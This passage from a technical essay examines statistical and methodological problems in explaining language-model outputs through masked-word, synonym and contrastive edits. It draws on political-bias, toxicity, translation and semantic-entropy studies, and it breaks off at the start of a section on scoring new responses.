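The gap between 38.3% and 49.8% is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but it could be due to topic. Headlines about Netanyahu cover different events from headlines in general, and articles about those events might lean right no matter how the headline is worded.

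The synonym test controls for topic. Replacing "lawsuit" with "legal case" and "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister" in the headline lowered the share of right-leaning articles by 18 percentage points. This is the closest the paper comes to an adversarial explanation, because the headline is supposed to keep its meaning. No particular share is correct, but if we adopt the norm that equivalent headlines should lead to right-leaning articles equally often, the drop exposes a fault in OLMo.

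The experiment does not yet provide an adversarial explanation of a single output, because its figures are averages over 100 headlines and don't identify a headline whose rate changed. ChatGPT supplied the synonyms, and the researchers report no check that they preserved the meaning. An article is also likely to repeat words from its headline, so PoliticalBiasBERT's label could depend on the name "Netanyahu" rather than on the article's slant.

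The researchers also point out that 31.4% is below even the 38.3% rate for random headlines, but this may be chance. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, and one would normally want at least 2. This calculation treats the uncertainties printed beside the percentages as standard errors, which measure how far an average is likely to be off. The researchers label them standard deviations, but their p-value of 0.008 can be reproduced only by reading them as standard errors.

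A bigger gap in the political study is that nobody replaced 20 other words with synonyms for comparison. The story study includes this kind of control. The mean negativity of OLMo's stories was 0.39 for the original prompts, 0.28 after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the sentences that the explanations had identified, and 0.31 after it paraphrased the same number of random sentences. Paraphrasing random sentences thus lowered the score by 0.08, compared with 0.11 for the identified sentences. The researchers suggest that chat models tend to rephrase things more positively, which would lower the score whichever sentences they were given.

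The comparison is slightly biased against the explanations, because in 31.6% of cases the random sentence was also part of an explanation. Even so, the difference of 0.03 is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.37.

In the toxicity experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts around five given words. OLMo's outputs were toxic 3.0% of the time when the words came from explanations, 2.3% when they came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts, and 0.6% for the original dataset. The evidence for using explanations is the 0.7-point gap between the first two rates. If the published standard deviations describe 100 prompts per group, the standard error of that gap is about 2.1 points, which is too large to conclude that either method works better.

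### How often chance produces an explanation

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a rate. Suppose that 60% of the articles for some headline lean right, and that masking a certain word has no effect. The chance that fewer than 5 of the 10 new articles lean right is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{10}{k} 0.6^k \, 0.4^{10-k} \approx 17\%$$

The algorithm tests every word in the headline. With ten words, none of which matters, the chance that at least one appears to explain the output is

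$$1 - (1 - 0.166)^{10} \approx 84\%$$

The algorithm requires a score below the threshold, but the published tables also list words that scored exactly 5/10. Both of OLMo's explanations for "The US must not obstruct necessary Israeli retaliation" ("The" and "obstruct") have this score. If 5/10 is low enough, the chance that an irrelevant word qualifies as an explanation rises from 17% to 37%, and the chance that at least one of ten does rises to 99%.

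A true rate of 60% is a hard case because it is close to the threshold. At a true rate of 90%, an irrelevant word would score 5/10 or less only about once in 600 tries. Many of the LLaMA headlines scored 9/10 or 10/10, so chance is unlikely to explain most of their results. Chance is a greater risk for OLMo, which often started from 6/10 or 7/10.

Choosing prompts for their high scores adds to the problem. A headline with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of scoring at least 8/10, which would make it look more strongly right-leaning than it is. When its masked versions score about 6/10, part of the apparent fall comes from chance in the original score, not from the masking.

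The toxicity study is especially prone to this effect. Goethals and colleagues ran each of 1,000 prompts 100 times on each model and kept those with the most toxic outputs for at least one model. A prompt whose true rate of toxic outputs is 3% has an 8% chance of scoring at least 6/100. If it is kept because of such a score, a test of any irrelevant word then has an 82% chance of giving a score below 5/100, so nearly every word in the prompt will seem responsible for the toxicity.

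Step 1 of the algorithm offers some protection because it samples the unedited prompt again. The same chance result would have to occur twice, which happens less than 1% of the time. However, the researchers don't say whether their published toxicity scores come from these new samples or from the run they used for selection.

Listing the five words with the lowest scores also exaggerates the effects, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is usually lower than it would be if measured again.

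### Blanks that change the task

Chance can't explain all the odd words, though. Of LLaMA's 100 continuations of a fragment that ends with 'led by a "band of merry Trump-', 27 were toxic. Masking either "a" or "of" lowered that to 0. Even if the true rate of toxic continuations were only 10%, getting none in 100 would happen about once in 38,000 tries.

Masking any one of at least five of the fragment's nine words left at most one toxic output. The underscore that replaced each word is a more plausible cause than the words themselves, since "a" and "of" seem unlikely to matter that much. These models continue the text they are given, and a sentence with a blank looks like a school exercise, so LLaMA may have written answer options or another exercise. That would make toxic text rarer whichever word was masked. LLaMA's toxicity prompts averaged 5.00 explanations, the most the algorithm allows,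 which fits this account.

The sentiment results also suggest that some masked prompts may have stopped the models from writing stories at all. Of the five sentence explanations that Goethals and colleagues print, four have a mean negativity of exactly 0.00. NLTK's scorer gives zero to a text without emotional words, but ten real stories would be unlikely to average zero in four cases out of five. One of these four explanations masks only the instruction "Finish the following story."

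The researchers found comparable results with the masking tokens that some models have, but those also leave a visible gap. Inserting a blank between two words without removing either would be a better check. If that lowers the rate as much as masking "of" did, the blank is responsible. Deleting the word or replacing it with a synonym would also help separate the effect of the blank from that of the missing word. The synonym has the advantage that the resulting pair of prompts could be adversarial.

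Goethals and colleagues call their explanations correct because masking the listed words lowered the score. That is true of the outputs they sampled, but it doesn't establish that the score would drop again in new samples, or that the masking caused the drop.

### More samples, fresh samples and stricter tests

The simplest remedy is to sample more for every word, but sampling again only for the words that passed often needs fewer samples in total. The next table uses the earlier headline with ten irrelevant words and a true rate of 60%. A word counts as an explanation if fewer than half of its outputs lean right.

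| Procedure | Outputs for the masked versions | Chance that an irrelevant word passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples per word | 100 | 84% |
| 10 samples, then 10 fresh ones for words that pass | about 117 | 24% |
| 100 samples per word | 1,000 | 16% |
| 10 samples, then 100 fresh ones for words that pass | about 266 | 3% |

The last procedure uses fewer samples and is safer than taking 100 samples for every word. The fresh samples also give a fairer estimate of the size of the effect, because nobody selected them for being low. But a first pass with only ten samples misses real effects. If masking a word lowers the true rate from 60% to 40%, ten samples will still give a score of 5/10 or higher about 37% of the time.

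Another remedy is to test whether the two rates differ, instead of only checking that they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both prompts had the same rate. For LLaMA's fall from 8/10 to 3/10 when "RFK" was masked, that probability is 0.07, which is above the conventional limit of 0.05.

Testing many words requires a stricter limit. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, recommend defaulting to the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. The RFK headline has ten words, so the limit becomes 0.005. OLMo's three words with 0/10 pass (p = 0.0007). Its two words with 1/10, "challenges" and "to", fail (p = 0.0055).

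A stricter limit makes real effects harder to detect, and more samples can compensate. In the approximation that Rauba and colleagues give, the number of samples needed for each prompt is proportional to

$$\left( \frac{z_{1-\alpha/(2m)} + z_{1-\beta}}{\omega} \right)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of tests, $\alpha$ the overall limit, $\beta$ the accepted chance of missing a real effect, and $\omega$ the size of the effect. Each $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve with the stated share of the area to its left. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, going from one test to twelve requires about 1.75 times as many samples per prompt, and halving $\omega$ requires four times as many.

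It also helps to report the edits that had no effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains a model to explain its behaviour in a structured report that gives the behaviour's baseline rate, the measured change in rate for each supported cause, and the failed hypotheses with their experiments. Readers can then see how many causes were tried before one seemed to work. In the paper's example, a model traces a random-number function correctly step by step but then states the wrong output range about 87% of the time. This example suits adversarial explanation because the correct range is a fact that doesn't depend on how the user words the question.

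### Comparing whole sets of outputs

A behaviour rate measures only a property someone chose in advance. Rauba and colleagues' method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, instead tests whether an edit changed the meaning of the outputs in any way. It needs an embedding model but no output classifier.

To measure the effect of an edit, the researchers sample $k$ outputs from the original prompt and $k$ from the edited prompt. They compute the cosine similarity between every pair of outputs from the original prompt, which shows how much the outputs vary without any edit. They then compute the similarity between each output from the original prompt and each output from the edited prompt. With $k = 10$, there are 45 similarities in the first group and 100 in the second. If the edit had no effect, the two groups should have similar distributions. The size of the effect is the Jensen-Shannon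 divergence between the two distributions.

A permutation test then checks whether the distance could be due to chance. It randomly reassigns the results to the two groups many times and counts how often the distance is at least as large as the observed one. The 2024 version shuffled the similarities, which is a mistake because they are not independent. The 145 similarities come from only 20 outputs, so one unusual output affects many of them. The 2025 version corrects this by shuffling the outputs and recomputing the similarities each time.

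The 2024 paper applied the test to paraphrased questions, since paraphrasing is the kind of edit that an adversarial explanation needs. At a significance threshold of 0.05, 5% of paraphrases significantly changed the outputs of GPT-3.5, compared with 15% for GPT-4 and 25% for LLaMA 3.1 8B. About 5% would be expected by chance, so GPT-3.5 shows no sensitivity to paraphrase here. These figures are rough, however, because they come from the uncorrected test.

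In the 2025 paper, Rauba and colleagues also restore something like a right answer. They asked models for heart-disease recommendations and separated edits that should change the advice, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk category, from edits that should not, such as a different name. A significant shift after a name change is therefore a fault, and the pair of prompts has most of what an adversarial explanation requires. The shift alone doesn't show what changed in the advice, so someone still has to read the outputs.

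The result also depends on the embedding model. The researchers told a model to act as a doctor, a nurse, a medical practitioner or a medical supervisor, and measured whether each role changed its answers to a medical question. None of the four roles had a significant effect when measured with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all four did with three other embedding models. Choosing an embedding model therefore poses the same problem as choosing an output partition.

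Taking more samples makes chance less of a problem, but almost any edit to a prompt shifts the output probabilities a little, and with enough samples a test will detect the shift. A significant result therefore doesn't mean that the edit matters to anyone. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, for example, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked LLaMA-3-8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The rate of "Yes" was 0.870 for the first question and 0.948 for the second, and with 168,700 answers to each, the difference was overwhelmingly significant. In one description of the experiment, the second question ends with "a great man", so more than the full stops may have changed.

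Acharyya and colleagues propose comparing the edited prompt with a whole set of harmless rewordings. They estimate the rate $\hat{p}_j$ for each of $m$ rewordings and the rate $\hat{p}'$ for the edited prompt, and compute

$$T = \min_{j} |\hat{p}_j - \hat{p}'|$$

The edit counts only if $T$ exceeds a chosen margin, meaning the edit's rate is far from that of *every* harmless rewording. This test suits counterfactual explanations, where the edit should have more effect than mere wording, but not adversarial ones. An adversarial edit is itself a harmless rewording, so the test would place it in the comparison set and treat its effect as background variation. To find adversarial pairs, one would pick the rewordings in the comparison set whose rates differ most, then confirm them with fresh samples.

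Rewordings can also produce misleading results when the same rewordings are used for several sets of answers. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had language models play shoppers with different profiles and say whether they would buy a product that a customer described. They split 50 ways of asking for sneakers into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half. The product was the same in both halves, but standard tests could report a difference more than 80% of the time at a significance threshold of 0.05. Each wording tends to push all the simulated shoppers in the same direction, so their answers are not independent evidence.

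They solve this by averaging over the shoppers and treating each wording as one observation. They also found that for nearly every model, 20 wordings with 5 answers each detected real differences better than 5 wordings with 20 answers each. The same advice probably applies to counterfactual explanations of a prompt. If masking "Trump" changes the articles for one version of a headline, testing the mask on several paraphrases would reveal more than sampling the original again.

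## Contrast with one named alternative output

A behaviour rate requires many samples and a rule for sorting them into classes. One can do without both by naming a single alternative text and asking why the model wrote one rather than the other. Suppose that a translator wrote $y$ for the source $x$, and that a user expected $y'$. The model assigns a probability to each text, so we can compute

$$D(x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y' \mid x)$$

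This difference is positive when $y$ is the more probable text. An edit from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ flips the contrast if $D(x)$ is positive and $D(\tilde{x})$ is negative.

The probability of an output text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the source and the tokens before it, so the text's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. In the earlier example, a model translated "Der Arzt hat gestern zwei Patienten entlassen" as "The doctor discharged two patients yesterday". The alternative here is "The doctor admitted two patients yesterday", and the edit moves "gestern" (yesterday) to the front of the German sentence without changing its meaning. The probabilities in this table are invented.

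| Token | Original German: "discharged" text | Original German: "admitted" text | Reordered German: "discharged" text | Reordered German: "admitted" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| doctor | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| discharged / admitted | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| two | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| patients | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| yesterday | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
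| Whole text | 0.218 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.036 |

For the original sentence, the verb contributes $\log(0.60/0.10) = 1.79$ to $D$. The word "patients" contributes $\log(0.80/0.90) = -0.12$, because it follows a different verb in each text. The other tokens cancel, so $D = 1.67$ and the right translation is 5.3 times as probable as the wrong one. After the edit, the verb contributes $-0.29$ and $D$ falls to $-0.41$, so the wrong translation is now more probable. "The" also becomes much less probable, because the English would more naturally begin with "Yesterday", but this doesn't affect $D$ because "The" still cancels.

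"Discharged" is right for both German sentences and "admitted" is wrong for both, so this flip exposes a fault. The two sentences therefore form an adversarial pair relative to the chosen alternative. If the alternative had been "The physician discharged two patients yesterday", which is also right, a flip would have been harmless.

Computing $D$ involves no sampling, so a flip can't be due to chance. The criterion also gives HotFlip the usable gradient it lacked with an output classifier. Both texts stay fixed while the source varies, so $D$ changes smoothly with the source embeddings, and HotFlip can estimate which word swap would lower $D$ most.

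Researchers first used this comparison to test translation models, not to explain them. In *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, Sennrich (2016) paired 97,000 reference translations each with a copy containing one type of error and checked whether the model gave the reference the higher probability. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) still uses such pairs for pronouns and other words whose translation depends on context. These tests compute the sign of $D$ for a source, but they don't show what in the source determines it.

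### Who chooses the foil

The idea comes from philosophy. Bas van Fraassen held that a why-question has a contrast class, a set of alternatives the asker has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than Eve, or why the apple rather than a pear. Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and argued that an answer should cite a causal difference between them. The German word "Arzt" (doctor) makes both English sentences more probable, so it doesn't explain why the model wrote one rather than the other.

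Tim Miller brought this work to artificial intelligence in a 2019 survey. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) recount in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that he considered the contrastive nature of explanations perhaps the most important lesson from the social sciences. They add that people rarely state the foil. When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the asker wanted to know why he robbed at all.

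Besch and Gerstenberg tested how listeners work out the foil. Four groups of about 50 people in the United States read the same 15 short scenes. In one scene, Sally opens a window in a hot room, although turning on the air conditioning would have worked better. The first group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the asker meant. The other groups chose from three events. The second group chose what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The third chose the alternative closest to what she did, and the fourth chose what could have happened instead.

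Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectations. The three judgments correlated strongly with one another, so the study can't fully separate them, but both of its statistical analyses favoured the first.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the scenes to four language models and asked each question 50 times. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent foil matched people's in 12 of 15 scenes and GPT-5.2's in 10. Mistral-7B's matched in 6, and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5, the average expected from guessing. For every model but Qwen, a simple regression linked the model's foils to its own judgments of what could have happened instead. In the stricter analysis, however, none of the models' judgments predicted their foils better than treating all three foils as equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg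 suggest that people using chatbots may need to state the foil.

When explaining generated text, it also seems best for the user to supply the foil where possible. A program could choose the model's second most probable output instead, but that will often be a near-copy, such as the same sentence with "physician" for "doctor". The study suggests that what the asker thinks could have happened is a better guide to the intended foil than closeness to what did happen. Naming a foil is easy for a mistranslated verb but much harder for a long answer that merely seems wrong. The study doesn't show how well people would do this, because it offered ready-made foils and concerned human actions rather than texts.

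### Attributing a choice to input words

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, apply the idea to a language model's choice of the next token. Their methods give each input token a score for how much it favours the token the model chose, $y_t$, over a foil token, $y_f$. In the version that erases input tokens, the score is

$$S(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

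Here $q$ is the model's raw score for a token, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ zeroed out. If erasing a word lowers the scores of both output tokens equally, the word's importance is zero, which fits Lipton's requirement of a difference.

For two candidates at the same position, the difference in raw scores equals the difference in log-probabilities. $S(x_i)$ is therefore the amount by which erasing the word lowers $D$, and if it exceeds $D$, the erasure makes $y_f$ score higher than $y_t$. Erasure requires running the model again for each input token. Yin and Neubig also give faster versions that estimate the effects from the gradient of $q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)$.

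The main example is GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution usually highlights the last word, "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows but not which verb. A contrastive explanation identifies "dog" as the word favouring "barking" over "crying", and "stop" as the word favouring it over "walking".

To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used sentences in which a grammatical rule determines which input word should matter. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". The contrastive methods generally ranked the right word higher than the ordinary ones did, especially when it was far from the predicted word. They sometimes did worse when it came immediately before the predicted word, as "this" does in "Phillip was lifting this mouse". In such cases, one ordinary gradient method nearly always ranked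 the right word first for GPT-2, while its contrastive version often didn't. The ordinary methods may have succeeded here just because they tend to highlight the last word anyway.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had ranked higher. The students made 4,000 judgments, 800 for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
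|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig used a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and word pairs, and they report that contrast significantly improved accuracy. But the gains are only about 1.5 percentage points, and the standard error of a simple comparison would be about 2.4 points. People found it hard to predict GPT-2's mistakes even with a contrastive explanation. The study comes close to the test that Madsen and colleagues wanted for adversarial examples, but each explanation concerned the same prediction that the participant had to guess. It therefore doesn't show whether the explanations help people predict what a model will do with a new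 text.

The methods also work for translation models. One model translated "your" in "You cannot bring your dog here" as the polite French "votre". A contrastive attribution comparing "votre" with the informal "ton" highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", two polite forms that the model had already written. The immediate reason for the choice was therefore in the unfinished translation rather than the English sentence.

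### Keeping the output and changing the source

*Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) introduced a method that reverses the roles of input and output by keeping one translation fixed and comparing its probability under different versions of the source. If the translation is more probable under an altered source than under the real one, it may be wrong.

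*As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) finds omissions by comparing a translation's probability given the full source with its probability given a shortened source. One German translation left out the English phrase "after landing". Deleting the phrase from the English source raised the translation's probability, which shows that the translation fits the shorter source better. The method repeats this for other phrases and reports every deletion that raises the probability.

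On English-German translations, the method found 19% of the sentences in which human annotators had marked an omission, compared with 6% for a system trained for the task. On Chinese-English, it found 62%, compared with 9%. It also raised more false alarms, and only about a quarter of the sentences it flagged had a marked omission. Language experts who examined the highlighted source phrases judged that the translator had mishandled 39% of them for English-German and 20% for Chinese-English.

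The deletion is a small edit that a reader can easily understand, but it changes the correct translation, so the pair isn't adversarial. It shows what the translation lacks, but not why the translator left it out.

The methods differ in what they change:

| Method | Source | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive translation pairs | fixed | two fixed texts | which text is more probable |
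| Contrastive attribution | fixed, or with one token erased at a time | two candidates for one token | a score for each input token |
| Contrastive conditioning | several versions | one fixed text | which source fits the text best |
| Search for a flip in $D$ | edited until $D$ changes sign | two fixed texts | an edited source |

Only a flip in $D$ gives a pair of inputs like the pair in an adversarial explanation. Luss and colleagues also change the prompt, but they score whatever new response the model produces instead of naming a foil in advance.

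### From one token to whole outputs

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain small language models' wrong answers through a single token in each answer. They look for the earliest token at which the answer goes wrong. Four other language models propose candidates, and people check those that at least two models agree on. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative token that leads to a correct answer when substituted for the error token. The error token must also be at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil, so that the model's choice between them doesn't depend on a tiny numerical difference.

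One request was for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, although " and" would have followed the instruction. In the attribution, the word "commas" in the prompt hardly counted against the comma, though it clearly did in a model with 4 billion parameters.

This procedure connects a one-token contrast to the correctness of the whole answer, but few failures meet its conditions. A usable pair of tokens was found for 17.0% of failures in tasks involving many steps and tools, 19.6% in code, 20.8% in following instructions and 40.7% in mathematics. Masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough, on average, to turn the model away from the error. For failures that build up over several steps, Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting phrases or reasoning steps in future work.

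Other recent methods explain a whole output without contrasting it with a foil. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens and estimates how much each prompt token contributes to the sum. *DeltaTrace* (2026) masks chosen prompt tokens, measures how the sum changes, and divides the change among those tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the response's probability with and without a given prompt token. Each method holds the response fixed, so one could apply any of them to $y$ and $y'$ and subtract the results, because $D$ is a difference between two summed log-probabilities.

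Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, warns that such scores mean little unless one specifies what stays fixed and which tokens may receive credit. When Nguyen let both the prompt and the model's own earlier tokens receive credit for the next token, the earlier tokens got 29% and the question 25%. The question also influenced those earlier tokens, so these figures don't show that it mattered less to the answer as a whole. Nguyen calls that mistaken inference the self-attribution fallacy.

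In the dog example, "votre" followed from the polite words before it. Using the whole informal sentence as the foil helps avoid this, because the two texts already differ at their first word, "Vous" or "Tu". The model has written nothing at that point, so only the English source can account for the difference.

### Length and paraphrases

Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, so $D$ tends to favour the shorter text. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a text of 6 tokens has a probability of 0.26 and one of 12 tokens only 0.07. The usual remedy, which Vamvas and Sennrich also use, is to divide by the number of tokens:

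$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log p(y \mid x)$$

Averaging log-probability over tokens treats the two texts equally, but padding can raise a text's score. Five tokens with a probability of 0.6 each have an average log-probability of $-0.51$. Adding five predictable tokens at 0.95 each raises the average to $-0.28$, although the longer text is less probable as a whole.

Measuring how much an edit changes $D$, instead of looking at its sign, cancels the shorter text's advantage only if that advantage is constant, and it can vary with the edit. If an edit lowers the probability of every token from 0.8 to 0.7, the log-probability falls by 0.80 for the 6-token text and by 1.60 for the 12-token text, so $D$ moves towards the shorter text only because of the difference in length. A foil of equal length avoids this problem for "discharged" and "admitted", but not for omissions, which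 necessarily shorten the text.

Paraphrases cause a different distortion. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.10 to its translation, which has only one natural wording, and 0.02 to each of ten wordings of the foil. The translation is five times as probable as any single wording of the foil, but the foil's meaning has a total probability of 0.20, twice the translation's.

One solution is to add up the probabilities of all the foil's wordings, but this requires a complete list of them. Dreyer and Marcu's networks of translations show how long such a list can be. If any wording is missing, the sum underestimates the foil's probability. Grouping sampled outputs by meaning avoids the need for a list but again requires a rule for which texts belong together.

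An easier remedy is to use a foil that differs from the output in one word. Most paraphrases of the rest of the sentence then apply to both texts. For example, "The physician discharged two patients yesterday" has a counterpart with "admitted". The two verbs may still have different numbers of synonyms, however, and the remedy fails for broad contrasts, such as a story with a happy ending rather than a sad one.

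### Texts that the model would not write

A more serious problem is that the model may write neither $y$ nor $y'$. After the edit in the doctor example, the two texts together have only 6% of the probability. The model would probably begin with "Yesterday" and might go on to translate the sentence correctly, in which case a user would see no mistake even though the contrast has flipped.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading such comparisons can be. They tested two faults that English-German translation models almost never produce: replacing a specific noun with the vague "Ding" (thing), and using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative. For each fault, large models and smaller ones trained to imitate them scored a correct translation and a copy containing the fault. The table shows how often the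 faulty copy scored higher.

| Fault | Correct text written by | Large translators | Small translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for another noun | people | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| "Ding" for another noun | machines | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Wrong genitive | people | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| Wrong genitive | machines | 0.1% | 0.4% |

With human translations, the test wrongly suggests that the small translators make the genitive mistake in almost one sentence in eleven. These models rarely write the way human translators do, so the test compares the scores they give to unfamiliar texts. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend using machine translations instead, which removes most of the false alarms but reduces the number of usable pairs, from 3,404 to 635 for the genitive.

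This remedy covers only part of what an explanation needs. The fact is the model's own output, but the foil usually comes from the user, and both texts may become improbable after the edit. The simplest check is to run the model on $\tilde{x}$ and see what it generates. That new output could also serve as the foil, so that the model generates both texts. But then the user no longer chooses the contrast, and somebody has to judge whether the two outputs differ in a way that matters.

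### Hidden probabilities and other foils

These methods can't be applied directly if the company behind a model returns only its text and not the probabilities. A second model can supply probabilities instead, as in Vamvas and Sennrich's search for omissions, which needs no access to the translator that wrote the text. Their search works because an omission is a property of the translation, whoever wrote it. But the second model's probabilities explain its own choice between $y$ and $y'$, and the first model may have chosen for other reasons.

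Counting samples is more faithful to the original model but practical only for short texts. In the doctor example, 1,000 samples for the edited source would contain about 24 copies of the "discharged" text and 36 of the "admitted" text. That difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so 1,000 samples would not reliably confirm the flip. For an output of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, ten billion samples would contain about two exact copies.

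Even with full access to the probabilities, changing the foil can change the explanation, as "crying" and "walking" did for "barking". Each explanation arguably answers a different question and is fine if reported with its foil, but a developer could still choose a foil that makes the model look good. For example, the developer could explain a biased translation by contrasting it with an absurd one, and the attribution would highlight sensible words.

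Trying many foils is a partial safeguard. Yin and Neubig used the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils for common words and grouped the foils for which GPT-2 relied on similar input words. When the model's choice was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group. A long list of foils may therefore yield only a few distinct explanations. Whole outputs have no such list, so one can test several foils but can't know which explanations the others would have given.

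## Contrast between free responses by meaning, score or behaviour

A user who asks why a chat model gave a certain answer often has no other text in mind to compare it with, so the contrast has to come from the model's responses. One can group sampled responses by meaning, score a new response against the original, or read a batch of responses and name a behaviour that stands out. Each method still needs an output partition, which one can define only after the model has written something.

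### Groups of answers that mean the same

A model that wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" isn't uncertain in any way that matters. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore group a model's answers by meaning before measuring its uncertainty. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that one can infer either from the other. Their procedure has four steps:

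1. Sample several answers to a question, usually ten.
2. Put the question in front of each answer. "Paris" is not a statement by itself, but after the question it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group, using a classifier trained to judge whether one passage entails another. If it finds entailment in both directions, the answer joins the group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
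4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.

For a group $c$, the last step gives

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Grouped by meaning, the two Paris answers have a combined probability of 0.9. When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, one can count the sampled answers in each group instead, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

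Both papers use the groups to compute semantic entropy, which is high when the answers spread over many meanings, and to predict which answers are wrong. Using the groups to define a label flip is a proposal that goes slightly beyond this work. One would sample answers to the original and edited prompts, group all the answers by meaning, and count a flip if the largest group differs between the two prompts.

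Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. The table shows ten invented answers to each of two versions of that question.

| Answer | "What is the target of sotorasib?" | "What does sotorasib target?" |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 2 | 2 |
| It targets KRAS G12C | 2 | 1 |
| The G12C mutant of KRAS | 2 | 0 |
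| KRAS G12D | 3 | 4 |
| It targets KRAS G12D | 0 | 2 |
| EGFR | 1 | 1 |

The largest group of answers is G12C for the first question and G12D for the second, with six answers each, so the label changes from right to wrong. Comparing exact wordings would miss this change, because "KRAS G12D" is the most common string in both columns. The questions mean the same thing and have the same right answer, so they form an adversarial pair if the shift also appears in a larger, new sample.

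Eikema and Aziz found that in translation, even the most probable text has very little probability. Grouping helps with this problem. In an experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, ten answers to a trivia question fell into an average of 1.89 groups when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. For questions about a supplied passage, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. For short factual answers, one group should therefore usually be clearly larger than the others, though less clearly when the model is wrong.

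A program finds the classes after sampling, so no one lists them in advance, but people chose the rule it applies and trained the classifier it uses. Kuhn and colleagues checked the classifier by labelling 300 answers by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on the trivia questions and 95.5% on the passage questions. Because the program compares each new answer with only one member of a group, a classifier error can make the result depend on the order of the answers.

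Mutual entailment is sometimes too strict as well. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in different groups. Farquhar and colleagues say the difference probably doesn't matter here. If a reworded question made the model give only the year more often, the largest group could change even though every answer was right.

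A looser rule that separates answers only when they contradict each other does not give a partition. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other, so it would belong to two groups.

The method fails completely for stories. Two stories written for the same prompt almost never entail each other, because each contains events that the other lacks. Ten stories will usually form ten groups of one. No group is then the largest, so whether an edit counts as a flip depends only on how the program breaks ties.

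Farquhar and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when GPT-4 wrote short biographies. A resampled sentence might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. They split each biography into factual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and grouped new answers to those questions. An edit to the biography prompt could then change the answer to one question, such as what the person did for a living. One could ask questions about a story in the same way, such as whether the dog survives. But a story raises any number of questions, so someone has to decide which one matters, and neither answer about the dog would be factually wrong.

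### Scoring a new response against the old one

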